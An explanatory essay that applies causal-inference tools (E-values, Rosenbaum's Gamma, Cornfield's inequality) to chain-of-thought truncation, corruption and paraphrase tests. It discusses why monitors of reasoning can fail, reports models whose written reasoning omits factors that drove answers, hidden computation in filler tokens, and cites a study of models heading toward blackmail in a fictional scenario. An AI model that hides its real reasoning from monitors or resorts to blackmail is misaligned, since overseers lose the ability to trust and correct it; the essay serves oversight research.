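# Bounding how much hidden computation could explain apparent reliance on written reasoning

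## What the tests measure and where hidden computation enters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People first got chat models to do this by telling them to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

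A model's chain of thought looks like a record of how it reached its answer, and may be one, but the text doesn't show the large amount of arithmetic the network does for each token. *Hidden computation* is the part of this processing that affects the answer but isn't stated in the chain of thought. How much hidden computation, and of what kind, would it take before experiments on the written text no longer supported the conclusions researchers draw from them?

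Those experiments measure *reliance*, which is the degree to which the answer would differ if the chain of thought were different or absent. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the reasoning written in the chain of thought and the computation that produced the answer. A model can rely on a chain of thought that is not faithful. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B thyroid cases that it could almost never diagnose without a chain of thought, so it clearly relied on its reasoning. By deleting the patient's sex from the case description and counting correct diagnoses, they showed that sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, yet the model almost never cited it as a factor in its written reasoning.

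*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that researchers measure faithfulness through behaviour because they cannot read off a model's internal computation and compare it with the text. Reliance is easier to measure because it concerns what the model would answer if given a different text, and an experimenter can supply one.

### Why overseers care

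Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of cheating or deception. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

The transformer architecture, which nearly all leading models use, gives a reason to expect this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones and can get back to the earlier layers only through a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. On easy tasks, the model may still write out its reasoning by default, but it could produce the answer without using what it wrote.

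If the text does not drive the answer, a monitor that reads the text is inspecting the wrong thing. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call the core problem misplaced trust. Their example is a medical rationale that justifies a recommendation but leaves out the spurious correlation behind it. Reliance alone doesn't make monitoring work, though. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer for 59 security problems. The jury matched the human verdict on the analysis 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

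### Three tests on one question

The standard tests of reliance go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one question, 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and chose that answer from five options.

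A *truncation* test cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. When the cut comes after the first sentence, the chain of thought contains only the fact that 30% of Huhulians own a TV. If the model still answers 7.2%, it did not need the written multiplication.

In a *corruption* test, the experimenter inserts an error and usually lets the model carry on from it. Here the inserted sentence put the share with four or more TVs at 20%. The model went on to write that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (The nearest option was still 7.2%. The edit changed the answer, but arithmetic alone doesn't account for where it went.)

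A *paraphrase* test rewords the written reasoning without changing its content. In an invented example, a reworded step might read, "Three in ten have a television; take 24% of that group and you get 7.2% of everyone." If accuracy stays the same, the original wording probably didn't carry information that a human reader would miss. If accuracy drops, something in the wording mattered.

### A diagram in words

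Statisticians describe all three tests with *potential outcomes*, the answers a model would give under stated conditions, whether or not anyone ran those conditions. The potential outcome $Y(c)$ is the answer the model gives when its chain of thought is $c$. The corruption test compares $Y(\text{original})$ with $Y(\text{corrupted})$.

In an ordinary run, where the model writes its own reasoning, causes flow like this:

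question → hidden computation → chain of thought → answer

hidden computation → answer

The chain of thought is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome, because the question affects the answer partly through the text. Hidden computation also affects both the text and the answer, which makes it a *confounder*, a common cause that can create an association between two things even if neither affects the other. Suppose the network works out 7.2% before writing anything. That figure will then appear in both the text and the answer on every run, though the text may have contributed nothing. Observing ordinary runs cannot rule this out. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with smoking and lung cancer, and the E-value and Rosenbaum's Gamma measure how strong an unseen common cause would have to be to produce such an association.

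When the experimenter edits the chain of thought, the arrow from hidden computation into the chain of thought disappears from the diagram, because the experimenter now decides what the text says. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's notation for this, where $do(s_k = s'_k)$ means that the experimenter sets reasoning step $k$ to a new sentence, whatever the model would have written there.

### The fixed-prompt argument

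A cleanly run test on a single prompt rules out confounding by unseen causes.

1. The experimenter fixes the prompt $q$, the model's weights and the sampling settings. The difficulty of the question is then the same in every condition, and so is any leaning the network has towards an answer before the reasoning begins.
2. An ordinary language model computes the probability of each next token from the tokens before it. *CausalFlip* (2026) sets this out formally for chains of thought. For an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ it gives $$p(y \mid q, c) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t}).$$
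3. The network's internal states are functions of those same tokens. When the experimenter submits an edited text, the network computes its states again from the edited text, give or take rounding. What it computed while writing the original is gone, except for whatever the surviving tokens convey.
4. One input remains, the random draw $U$ that selects tokens from the probabilities. Each run gets a fresh draw, and the draw has nothing to do with which text the experimenter chose.
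5. So $Y(c) = f(q, c, U)$, with $U$ independent of the choice of text. The rate at which the model gives answer $y$ when it is shown $c$ equals the probability that $Y(c) = y$.

A confounder would have to influence both the choice of edit and the answer. The prompt doesn't vary, the random draw doesn't influence the edit, and the internal states affect the answer but come after the edit, so none of them can be a confounder. Sampling error remains, but more runs will shrink it. An E-value for this comparison would describe how strong a common cause would have to be, when the design has already excluded one.

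Researchers often rely on this argument without stating it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) keeps the query identical across conditions and attributes any change in the answer to the injected reasoning. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) are more explicit in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They assume that every run starts from a fresh state, that the randomness has the same distribution in both conditions, and that only the intervention differs. Their interventions change the prompt, however, and the model still writes its own reasoning.

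The argument also covers tests in which the model keeps reasoning after the edit. The new sentences are consequences of the edit, so the measured effect includes their contribution. In the TV question, for example, the effect of changing 24% to 20% includes the effect of the model then writing "6%" and naming an option.

However, the argument establishes only that swapping one text for another changed the answers. It does not identify which feature of the text was responsible or show that the text describes the computation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) themselves note in *Thought Branches* that text can causally affect behaviour without straightforwardly explaining the model's internals.

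### Where the argument fails

The argument requires the experimenter to control all the text that the model conditions on, which is often impossible with commercial models. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from the processed version, such as a summary, that a provider may release instead. If an experimenter edits the summary while the raw reasoning stays in the model's context, the raw reasoning is an unrecorded common cause of the summary and the answer, so the comparison is no longer clean. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, could not test the proprietary frontier models that interested them most, because outsiders cannot supply the start of the reasoning through those models' interfaces. The fixed-prompt argument therefore works best on open-weight models, which are not the ones most people use.

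It also requires the tokens to determine the internal states. Some experimental models reason in a "latent" chain of thought, where each step is a vector of numbers instead of words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies these models by replacing the vectors. If such a model also writes some text, editing the text leaves the vectors in place, and they can carry information from the question to the answer without it appearing in the text. The same problem can occur in an ordinary transformer if the test software reuses stored activations from the original run after the text has changed. Bürger and colleagues did something similar on purpose. To isolate one causal path, they froze the internal state of a chain of thought while they altered the prompt. This is a valid experiment, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing the text.

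Finally, the choice of edit must not depend on the outcome. Suppose the model's answer flips by chance on 10% of runs. An experimenter who tries ten harmless edits and keeps any that flips the answer will find at least one about 65% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

Choosing which runs to edit can cause a milder version of the same trouble. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) edited only generations in which the model had been correct. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) kept only problems that every model in the study had solved, so that later errors would come from the edits. This is sensible, but some correct answers are lucky. The luck does not carry over to the new run, so even a harmless edit can seem to lower accuracy. A control edit that preserves meaning helps with this, and *Correctness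 Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that includes one alongside the edit that ought to change the answer.

### Five ways hidden computation still matters

Even after confounding has been ruled out, hidden computation can change the meaning of a result in five ways.

One is a direct route from question to answer. The network may compute 7.2% from the question and answer accordingly, regardless of what is in the text. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A direct route makes the effect of an edit small, and the test measures that small effect accurately. But a small effect doesn't show that the network didn't use the text in the ordinary run. If the network can get 7.2% from either the question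 or the text, removing the text won't change the answer, even if the network took the figure from the text when it was there.

*Question-only accuracy*, a model's accuracy when it must answer with no chain of thought, gives a first idea of how much the direct route from prompt to answer can do. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced the internal states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run that had no reasoning, and measured how far the probability of the reference answer fell. In their frozen-state experiment, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without seeing a certain patient attribute, cut it off at the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer, added the attribute to the prompt and recomputed only the answer. The resulting effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for "query on thyroxine". Most of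 the attributes' influence had therefore gone through the chain of thought, which hardly ever acknowledged it.

Another possibility is *computation at the token positions*. Every token in the context gives the network another column of processing, which it may use for work unrelated to the words. A truncation test removes the words and the positions together, so if the model gets the TV question wrong after truncation, it may have needed the sentence containing the multiplication or just the extra positions to do the multiplication. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, which seemed to rule out the second explanation, but newer models have given different results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites work by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step lookup questions from 18% to 34%.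 *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B can also beat its no-reasoning baseline with filler that carries no information about the problem. Filler is an imperfect control, however, because some kinds shift the model into a different mode of behaviour. In one multiplication set-up, filler made of animal names or fruits drove accuracy to nearly zero.

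An edit can also affect the answer because the model reacts to a transcript that now contradicts the prompt, and this reaction becomes part of the measured effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two ways of changing the same reasoning step in Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the step in the text moved the final answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases. Patching the step, which replaces the internal activations there and leaves the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the stated steps matter, since the model may be reacting to the inconsistency. That may be right, but the 11-point gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the gap may come from patches that failed. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt should work nearly every time, but it moved the answer in only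 83% of cases.

The reaction can also have the opposite effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were on course to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated in that context had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the blackmail. Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recover from inserted errors, helped by phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing tended to remove those phrases, and accuracy fell. Their paraphrase was therefore a *compound edit*, which changes several things at once, so its effect cannot be attributed to any one of them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies another compound edit in corruption tests, which can change the text of the stated answer along with the reasoning.

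None of this requires the model to recognise that someone has tampered with its text. Even when Napa and colleagues warned four open models that their reasoning might contain changes, the models detected them at rates only modestly above chance.

Hidden computation becomes a *common cause* again when researchers pool questions carelessly or work from logs. The network's state at the end of the question is identical on every run of a single prompt, so it can't explain differences between those runs, but it varies across prompts. In an invented log of 200 runs, half are on easy questions and half on hard ones. The model answers 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly, whether or not it writes a checking step. It writes one on 20 of the easy runs and 80 of the hard ones. When the runs are pooled, those with a checking step are right 50% of the time and those without one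 80% of the time. Checking appears to reduce accuracy, but the whole 30-point difference comes from question difficulty, as the network internally represents it.

Pooling is harmless if the experimenter assigns edits at random or applies both texts to every question. It does harm when the kind of edit depends on the question, or when the experimenter drops unusable edits and most of them come from hard questions. E-values and Gamma are useful in these cases.

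The last of the five is the *missing counterfactual* of a single sampled run. A model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same text. If it answers 7.2% with the original reasoning and 4.67% with the corrupted version, the edit may have caused the difference, or the two samples may have differed by chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't settle which, because, as Bürger and colleagues explain for edits to the prompt, a small change in the probabilities at one token can change the rest of the text. Two seeds can even produce identical chains of thought in one condition and different answers in the other, so a rule that labels a run "influenced" whenever its answer flips would give opposite labels to identical texts.

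Even with unlimited sampling and no confounding, the success rates alone don't determine how often corrupting the text would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model is right on 70% of runs with the original text and 40% with the corrupted text. The average effect is then 30 points, as the fixed-prompt argument guarantees. But the share of runs in which the model would have been right with the original text and wrong with the corrupted text could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 30% if every run that succeeds with the corrupted text would also succeed with the original, and 60% if the two kinds of success overlap as little as possible.

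## Smoking and lung cancer: the strength a hidden cause would need

Statisticians developed the main tools for judging unseen common causes during a dispute about smoking and lung cancer. By the mid-1950s, many studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among nonsmokers. But nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so researchers had to compare people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke. Anyone who studies a log of a language model's ordinary runs also has to make comparisons without random assignment.

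The most prominent sceptic was Ronald Fisher, who had made randomised experiments a standard part of statistics. Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, offered two other explanations. A pre-cancerous condition might lead people to smoke, or a person's genotype might be a confounder that influences both smoking and cancer.

Fisher then looked for evidence that genes affect smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he compared the smoking habits of male twins in Germany. The twins differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and in 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%). A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on female twins, some of whom had grown up apart. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 identical pairs separated around birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs raised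 together, so copying didn't seem to explain the resemblance.

This is decent evidence that genotype influences smoking. It leaves open whether the same genes cause lung cancer, and how strongly.

Fisher also discounted the findings that heavy smokers had more cancer than light smokers and that people who quit had less. He thought any theory that explained the main association would explain these too. That's fair if the genotype also influences how much people smoke and whether they quit. But Fisher never calculated how strong the genotype's influence would have to be.

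### Cornfield's inequality

In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) calculated how strong a hidden cause would need to be to explain the link between the two. The epidemiologist Charles Poole lays out their algebra in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, along with results from a large study of American men. In that study, smokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 104 per 100,000 person-years, and nonsmokers at 10. The *risk ratio*, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, was about 10.7.

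Could a genotype produce this ratio if smoking did nothing?

1. Let $p_1$ be the share of smokers who carry the genotype, and let $p_0$ be the smaller share of nonsmokers who carry it.
2. Assume that smoking has no effect. The risk of lung cancer then depends only on genotype. Call it $a$ for carriers and $b$ for everyone else, with $a > b > 0$.
3. Each group's overall risk is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, so the observed risk ratio is $$RR = \frac{p_1 a + (1-p_1)b}{p_0 a + (1-p_0)b}.$$
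4. Multiply the bottom of this fraction by $p_1/p_0$. The result is $p_1 a + \frac{p_1}{p_0}(1-p_0)b$, which is larger than the top, because $p_1/p_0$ exceeds 1 and $1-p_0$ exceeds $1-p_1$.
5. Therefore $p_1/p_0 > RR$.

The genotype would have to be more than 10.7 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If 5% of nonsmokers carried it, more than 53% of smokers would have to carry it. If 10% of nonsmokers carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to, which is impossible.

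A matching inequality holds for the link between genotype and cancer. Smokers' risk can't exceed $a$ and nonsmokers' risk can't fall below $b$, so $a/b$ must be at least $RR$. Poole points out that the 1959 paper didn't prove this result, although people often credit it to that paper too. James Schlesselman published a formal proof in 1978.

The inequality made it possible to test proposed hidden causes. One of Cornfield's coauthors, Abraham Lilienfeld, had asked people whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. Of 903 smokers, 18 answered "very often", compared with 7 of 903 nonsmokers. This was the "neurotic trait" most strongly associated with smoking in the survey, but it was only 2.6 times as common among smokers, so it could not account for a tenfold difference in lung cancer, however much it raised the risk.

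### From two conditions to one number

Cornfield's inequality and its counterpart each constrain only one link, so a confounder can satisfy both and still be too weak to explain the association. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a bound on the two links together.

Let $r$ be the largest permitted value of $p_1/p_0$, and let $d = a/b$ be the factor by which the confounder multiplies the risk. Dividing the top and bottom of Cornfield's fraction by $b$ gives the risk ratio that confounding alone can produce: $$\frac{1+(d-1)p_1}{1+(d-1)p_0}.$$

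To make this as large as possible, give $p_0$ its smallest permitted value, $p_1/r$. The fraction then grows as $p_1$ grows, so the worst case is $p_1 = 1$, where everyone in the exposed group has the factor. Substituting gives the *bounding factor*: $$B = \frac{rd}{r+d-1}.$$

The true risk ratio is at least $RR/B$. This derivation assumes one yes-or-no confounder that multiplies risk equally in both groups. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the same limit holds for any number of confounders of any type, even if their effects differ between the groups. In the general version, $r$ and $d$ are the largest ratios across the confounder's categories. "Without assumptions" describes only the inequality, and they acknowledge that choosing particular values of $r$ and $d$ is an assumption.

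If $d$ grows without limit, $B$ approaches $r$, which recovers Cornfield's condition. If both links equal 10.73, the risk ratio in the smoking study, then $B$ is 5.63. Dividing 10.73 by 5.63 leaves a risk ratio of at least 1.91, so even a confounder that strong would not fully explain the association.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned the bounding factor into a single number by making the two links equal. Set $r = d = E$ and ask when $B$ reaches the observed risk ratio: $$RR = \frac{E^2}{2E-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E^2 - 2RR\,E + RR = 0.$$

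One solution of this quadratic is below 1 and makes no sense here. The other is the *E-value*: $$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unseen confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away the association between them. If the observed risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value.

E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men and found a risk ratio of 10.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.02 to 14.36. The E-value is $10.73 + \sqrt{10.73 \times 9.73} = 20.95$. For the lower confidence limit, it is $8.02 + \sqrt{8.02 \times 7.02} = 15.52$. (VanderWeele and Ding also give 20.9 and 15.9 for this study, because there they start from the difference between the two risks and its confidence interval.)

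With an E-value of 21, a genotype that just meets the threshold could explain away the association only if it were strangely distributed, carried by every smoker and about one nonsmoker in 21. If 21% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers carried it instead, and it still multiplied the risk of cancer by 21, the spurious risk ratio would be only about 4.3. VanderWeele and Ding note more generally that a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain away the association but need not.

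One link can be weaker than the E-value if the other is strong enough to compensate. In the invented log of 200 runs from the previous section, runs without a checking step were right 1.6 times as often as runs with one, which gives an E-value of 2.6. Easy questions were 4 times as common among the runs without a checking step, and the model was 2.25 times as likely to get an easy question right as a hard one. The bounding factor is 1.71, which is above 1.6, so the two links together are enough to explain the whole association even though one is below 2.6.

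### Gamma for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a different measure for studies that pair each exposed person with a similar unexposed person. Matching accounts for traits the researchers measured, such as age, but two matched people may still have had different chances of becoming smokers because of something nobody recorded. *Gamma* (Γ) is a limit on how different those chances can be.

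Two matched people, $i$ and $j$, have probabilities of smoking $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, so their odds of smoking are $\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)$ and $\pi_j/(1-\pi_j)$. We assume that the ratio of the first odds to the second, $\omega$, lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma = 1$, the two people have equal chances of smoking, as in a randomised experiment. When $\Gamma = 2$, one person's odds may be up to twice the other's.

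Given that exactly one person in the pair smokes, the probability that person $i$ is the smoker is $$\frac{\pi_i(1-\pi_j)}{\pi_i(1-\pi_j)+\pi_j(1-\pi_i)} = \frac{\omega}{1+\omega},$$ which is at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer. The same people would then die of it whoever smoked. Pairs in which both die or neither dies show no difference between the smoker and the nonsmoker, so the test uses only the *discordant* pairs, in which exactly one dies. In the worst case, the person who dies is always the one whose unseen factor made smoking more likely, so the chance that this person is the smoker is at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

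Rosenbaum's textbook *Observational Studies* applies the method to matched pairs from Hammond's research. There were 122 discordant pairs. The smoker died in 110 and the nonsmoker in 12. For each value of Γ, the binomial distribution gives the largest probability of seeing at least 110 smoker deaths if smoking were harmless:

| Γ | Worst-case chance that the smoker is the one who died | Worst-case probability of 110 or more |
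|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| 3 | 75% | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.023 |
| 5.5 | 85% | 0.052 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.097 |

The result stops being significant at the one-sided 5% level when Γ reaches about 5.47. To have that effect, an unseen factor would have to make the odds of being the smoker more than five times as high for one of two matched people as for the other, and also predict almost perfectly which of them would die. For the expected split to be 110 to 12, Γ would have to be $110/12$, or about 9.2.

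Why is 5.47 so much smaller than an E-value of 15 or 21? The main reason is that Gamma limits only the link with smoking and allows the link with death to be as strong as possible. Limiting both makes the comparison fairer. Suppose the unseen factor multiplies one person's odds of being the pair's smoker by $\Lambda$ and the same person's odds of being the one who dies by $\Delta$. If smoking is harmless, these are separate events. The smoker is the one who dies if both go the way the factor pushes them, or if neither does. The odds of this are $$\frac{\Lambda\Delta + 1}{\Lambda + \Delta}.$$

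Setting this equal to 5.47 with $\Lambda = \Delta$ gives about 10.9 for each link. The remaining gap comes from different data and a different scale, so a Gamma from one study is not directly comparable with an E-value from another.

Gamma suits data that come in pairs, and a later section uses it on sampled reasoning.

### Why the argument persuaded people about smoking

The case against a hidden cause rested largely on the size of the effect. Hormone replacement therapy is a contrasting case. Several observational studies found less cardiovascular disease among women who took it, but randomised trials then found that it increased the risk. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, a confounder with an odds ratio of only 1.13 with the therapy could have explained the apparent benefit. Almost any difference in health or income between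 women who took the therapy and women who didn't might be that strong.

It also mattered that Fisher had named a particular kind of cause. A genotype is fixed before anyone starts smoking, so Fisher readily accepted that it couldn't explain why lung cancer had become more common over the decades. Researchers could also look for genetic differences between smokers and nonsmokers and check whether they came near tenfold. If he had proposed only "some unknown factor", his claim would have been harder to argue against, because researchers wouldn't have known where to look.

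Finally, people had some idea of how strongly personal traits differ between smokers and nonsmokers. The most strongly associated trait in Lilienfeld's survey had a ratio of 2.6, while the algebra showed that a hidden cause would need a ratio above 10. Without such a comparison, there would be no way to judge whether 10 was implausibly large. Cornfield and colleagues relied on this outside knowledge when they wrote of their hypothetical agent that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

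In a 2009 commentary that Schield reproduces in an editorial on Cornfield, the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke warned that a small risk ratio doesn't mean an association is confounded. It is hard to think of a confounder that could explain a large risk ratio, and easier when the ratio is small, but smaller effects may just need other kinds of evidence, such as experiments on the biological mechanism.

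### Objections to E-values

One objection to E-values is that researchers compute them automatically and judge them against a fixed cut-off. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* calls E-values above 9 "high" and cites 1.25 as a threshold for potentially causal effects. It also wrongly expands the name as "expected values". VanderWeele and Ding proposed no cut-off, and complained about the damage that the 0.05 threshold for p-values had done.

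Automation may make this worse. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) tested four language models on 11 published estimates. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated every E-value correctly, and their verdicts on whether confounding could explain the result mostly followed the size of the E-value. Xiang and colleagues count this as a success, but a model could produce the same pattern by calling confounding "unlikely" when the E-value is large and "highly likely" when it is small, without assessing any real confounder.

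Selective reporting is a related problem. Defenders of the measure concede in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* that researchers probably report E-values more often when they are large. They propose that journals require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study, whether it uses E-values or a more detailed method. This would help with missing E-values, but it could also encourage the box-ticking that critics dislike.

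*The impossible confounder*, which applies Cornfield's reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines, gives a correct calculation but the wrong rule. It requires only that the product of the confounder's two risk ratios reach the observed ratio. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it makes confounders seem able to explain far more than they can. For smoking, two risk ratios of 3.3 would meet the condition, but their bounding factor is only 1.9, which leaves a risk ratio of more than 5 unexplained.

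A deeper objection is that the E-value depends on whether the outcome is counted as survival or death. Suppose that 90% of patients survive with a treatment and 80% survive without it. The risk ratio for survival with the treatment is 1.125, which gives an E-value of 1.5. The risk ratio for death without the treatment is 2, which gives an E-value of 3.4. The same result therefore looks fragile when measured by survival and fairly robust when measured by death.

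The two E-values are consistent because they measure the confounder's strength in different units. When 80% of people survive, no factor can multiply survival by 1.5 across the whole group, but a reader who sees only "E-value 1.5" won't know this. This is a serious problem for accuracy data, because a researcher may count either right or wrong answers.

For common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. The odds ratio here is $9/4 = 2.25$, its square root is 1.5, and the E-value is about 2.4 whichever outcome the analyst counts. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) avoids the approximation by bounding odds ratios directly. For a yes-or-no confounder with equally strong links to the treatment and the outcome, the bound is $$OR \leq \left(\frac{\Lambda+1}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}\right)^2,$$ where $\Lambda$ is now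 the confounder's odds ratio with each of them. Explaining away 2.25 would require $\Lambda$ to be about 6.9. That number is the same whether one counts deaths or survivors, but it is on the odds scale, so it isn't comparable to an ordinary E-value.

Poole argues that the preference for ratios harmed the smoking debate. Smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of nonsmokers. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, so Cornfield's inequality could not rule it out as the explanation, but a comparison of differences could. If smoking has no effect, step 3 of the derivation gives $$\text{risk difference} = (a-b)(p_1-p_0),$$ and since $a-b$ can't exceed 1, the confounder's prevalence must differ between the groups by at least as much as the risk does. The prevalence of bad temper differed by 1.2 percentage points, while the risk of coronary death in Hammond and Horn's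 study differed by 1.3 points, by Poole's estimate. Bad temper therefore could not explain the gap even if everyone who had it died of coronary disease.

Cornfield and colleagues had stopped one line short of this result and wrote that the difference "leads to no useful conclusion". Poole conjectures that missing the result delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979. The delay may have had other causes. A confounder that passes a test on one scale may still fail on the other, so both are worth checking.

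The most important objection to E-values is that they don't measure how plausible the required confounding is. Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, tries to address this by assigning a probability distribution to the strength of confounding. For a study linking industrial pollutants to hypertension, with a risk ratio of 2.41 and an E-value of 4.25, Costa puts the probability of confounding strong enough to explain away the association at about 0.004.

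That figure is too low even under Costa's own assumptions. Costa's parameter is the *total* factor by which confounding inflates the risk ratio. A total of 2.41 is enough to explain the result away, whereas 4.25 is the strength each separate link would need. Under the distribution that Costa assumes before looking at the data, the factor has about an 8% chance of exceeding 2.41 and a 0.4% chance of exceeding 4.25. Because data cannot separate the true effect from confounding, the answer depends heavily on that distribution. The distribution is a researcher's guess, though the method usefully makes it explicit.

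VanderWeele and Ding reply that they always meant the E-value to leave this judgement to readers who know the subject. They also stress that the judgement depends on what a study has already adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring after adjustment for income, education and occupation than after adjustment for a college degree alone, because the unseen factor must act through something other than those three.

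They also suggest leaving out each measured covariate in turn to see how strong a confounder it would have been. If the strongest known covariate has links of 1.5, an unknown one with links of 7 is hard to believe. This is a modern form of Lilienfeld's comparison, and its reliability depends on which covariates were measured.

As a rough guide, VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medicine and social science, and that variables with effects that large on both exposure and outcome are rarer still. There is no good reason to apply this guide to neural networks. A model may get easy questions right several times as often as hard ones and write very different reasoning for each. "Hidden computation" is also a much vaguer alternative explanation than Fisher's genotype. To judge an E-value computed from a model's logs, a researcher would need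 to measure something like question-only accuracy for each question and test how strongly it predicts both the model's text and its answer.

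## Truncation: the share of answers that needed the text

A full truncation test includes cutting the chain of thought before its first sentence, so it measures how accurately the model answers from the question alone. Comparing that accuracy with accuracy after the complete text generally gives only a range for the share of answers that needed the text.

### The 2023 experiment

Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a dialogue model with 175 billion parameters. They took questions from eight multiple-choice sets and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, far less than a current reasoning model writes. The team cut each chain at every sentence boundary, starting with no text, and asked the model for its answer. They recorded how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete text.

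An *area over the curve* summarises the results for each set. The curve plots the share of matching answers against the fraction of the text the model received, and the area lies between this curve and the 100% line. An area of 0.44 means that truncation changed 44% of the answers, averaged over the places where the text was cut.

| Set | Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
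|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | logic, from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | completing a passage | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | harder school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
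| ARC (Easy) | school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on the three science sets at the bottom.

Many of those changes didn't help. With the text, the model was right on only 43% of AQuA runs, so at least 17% of runs must have changed to a wrong answer. LogiQA has the second-largest area, but the text raised accuracy by just one point on LogiQA and lowered it by nearly five on HellaSwag. The area includes all dependence on the text, even when the text makes answers worse.

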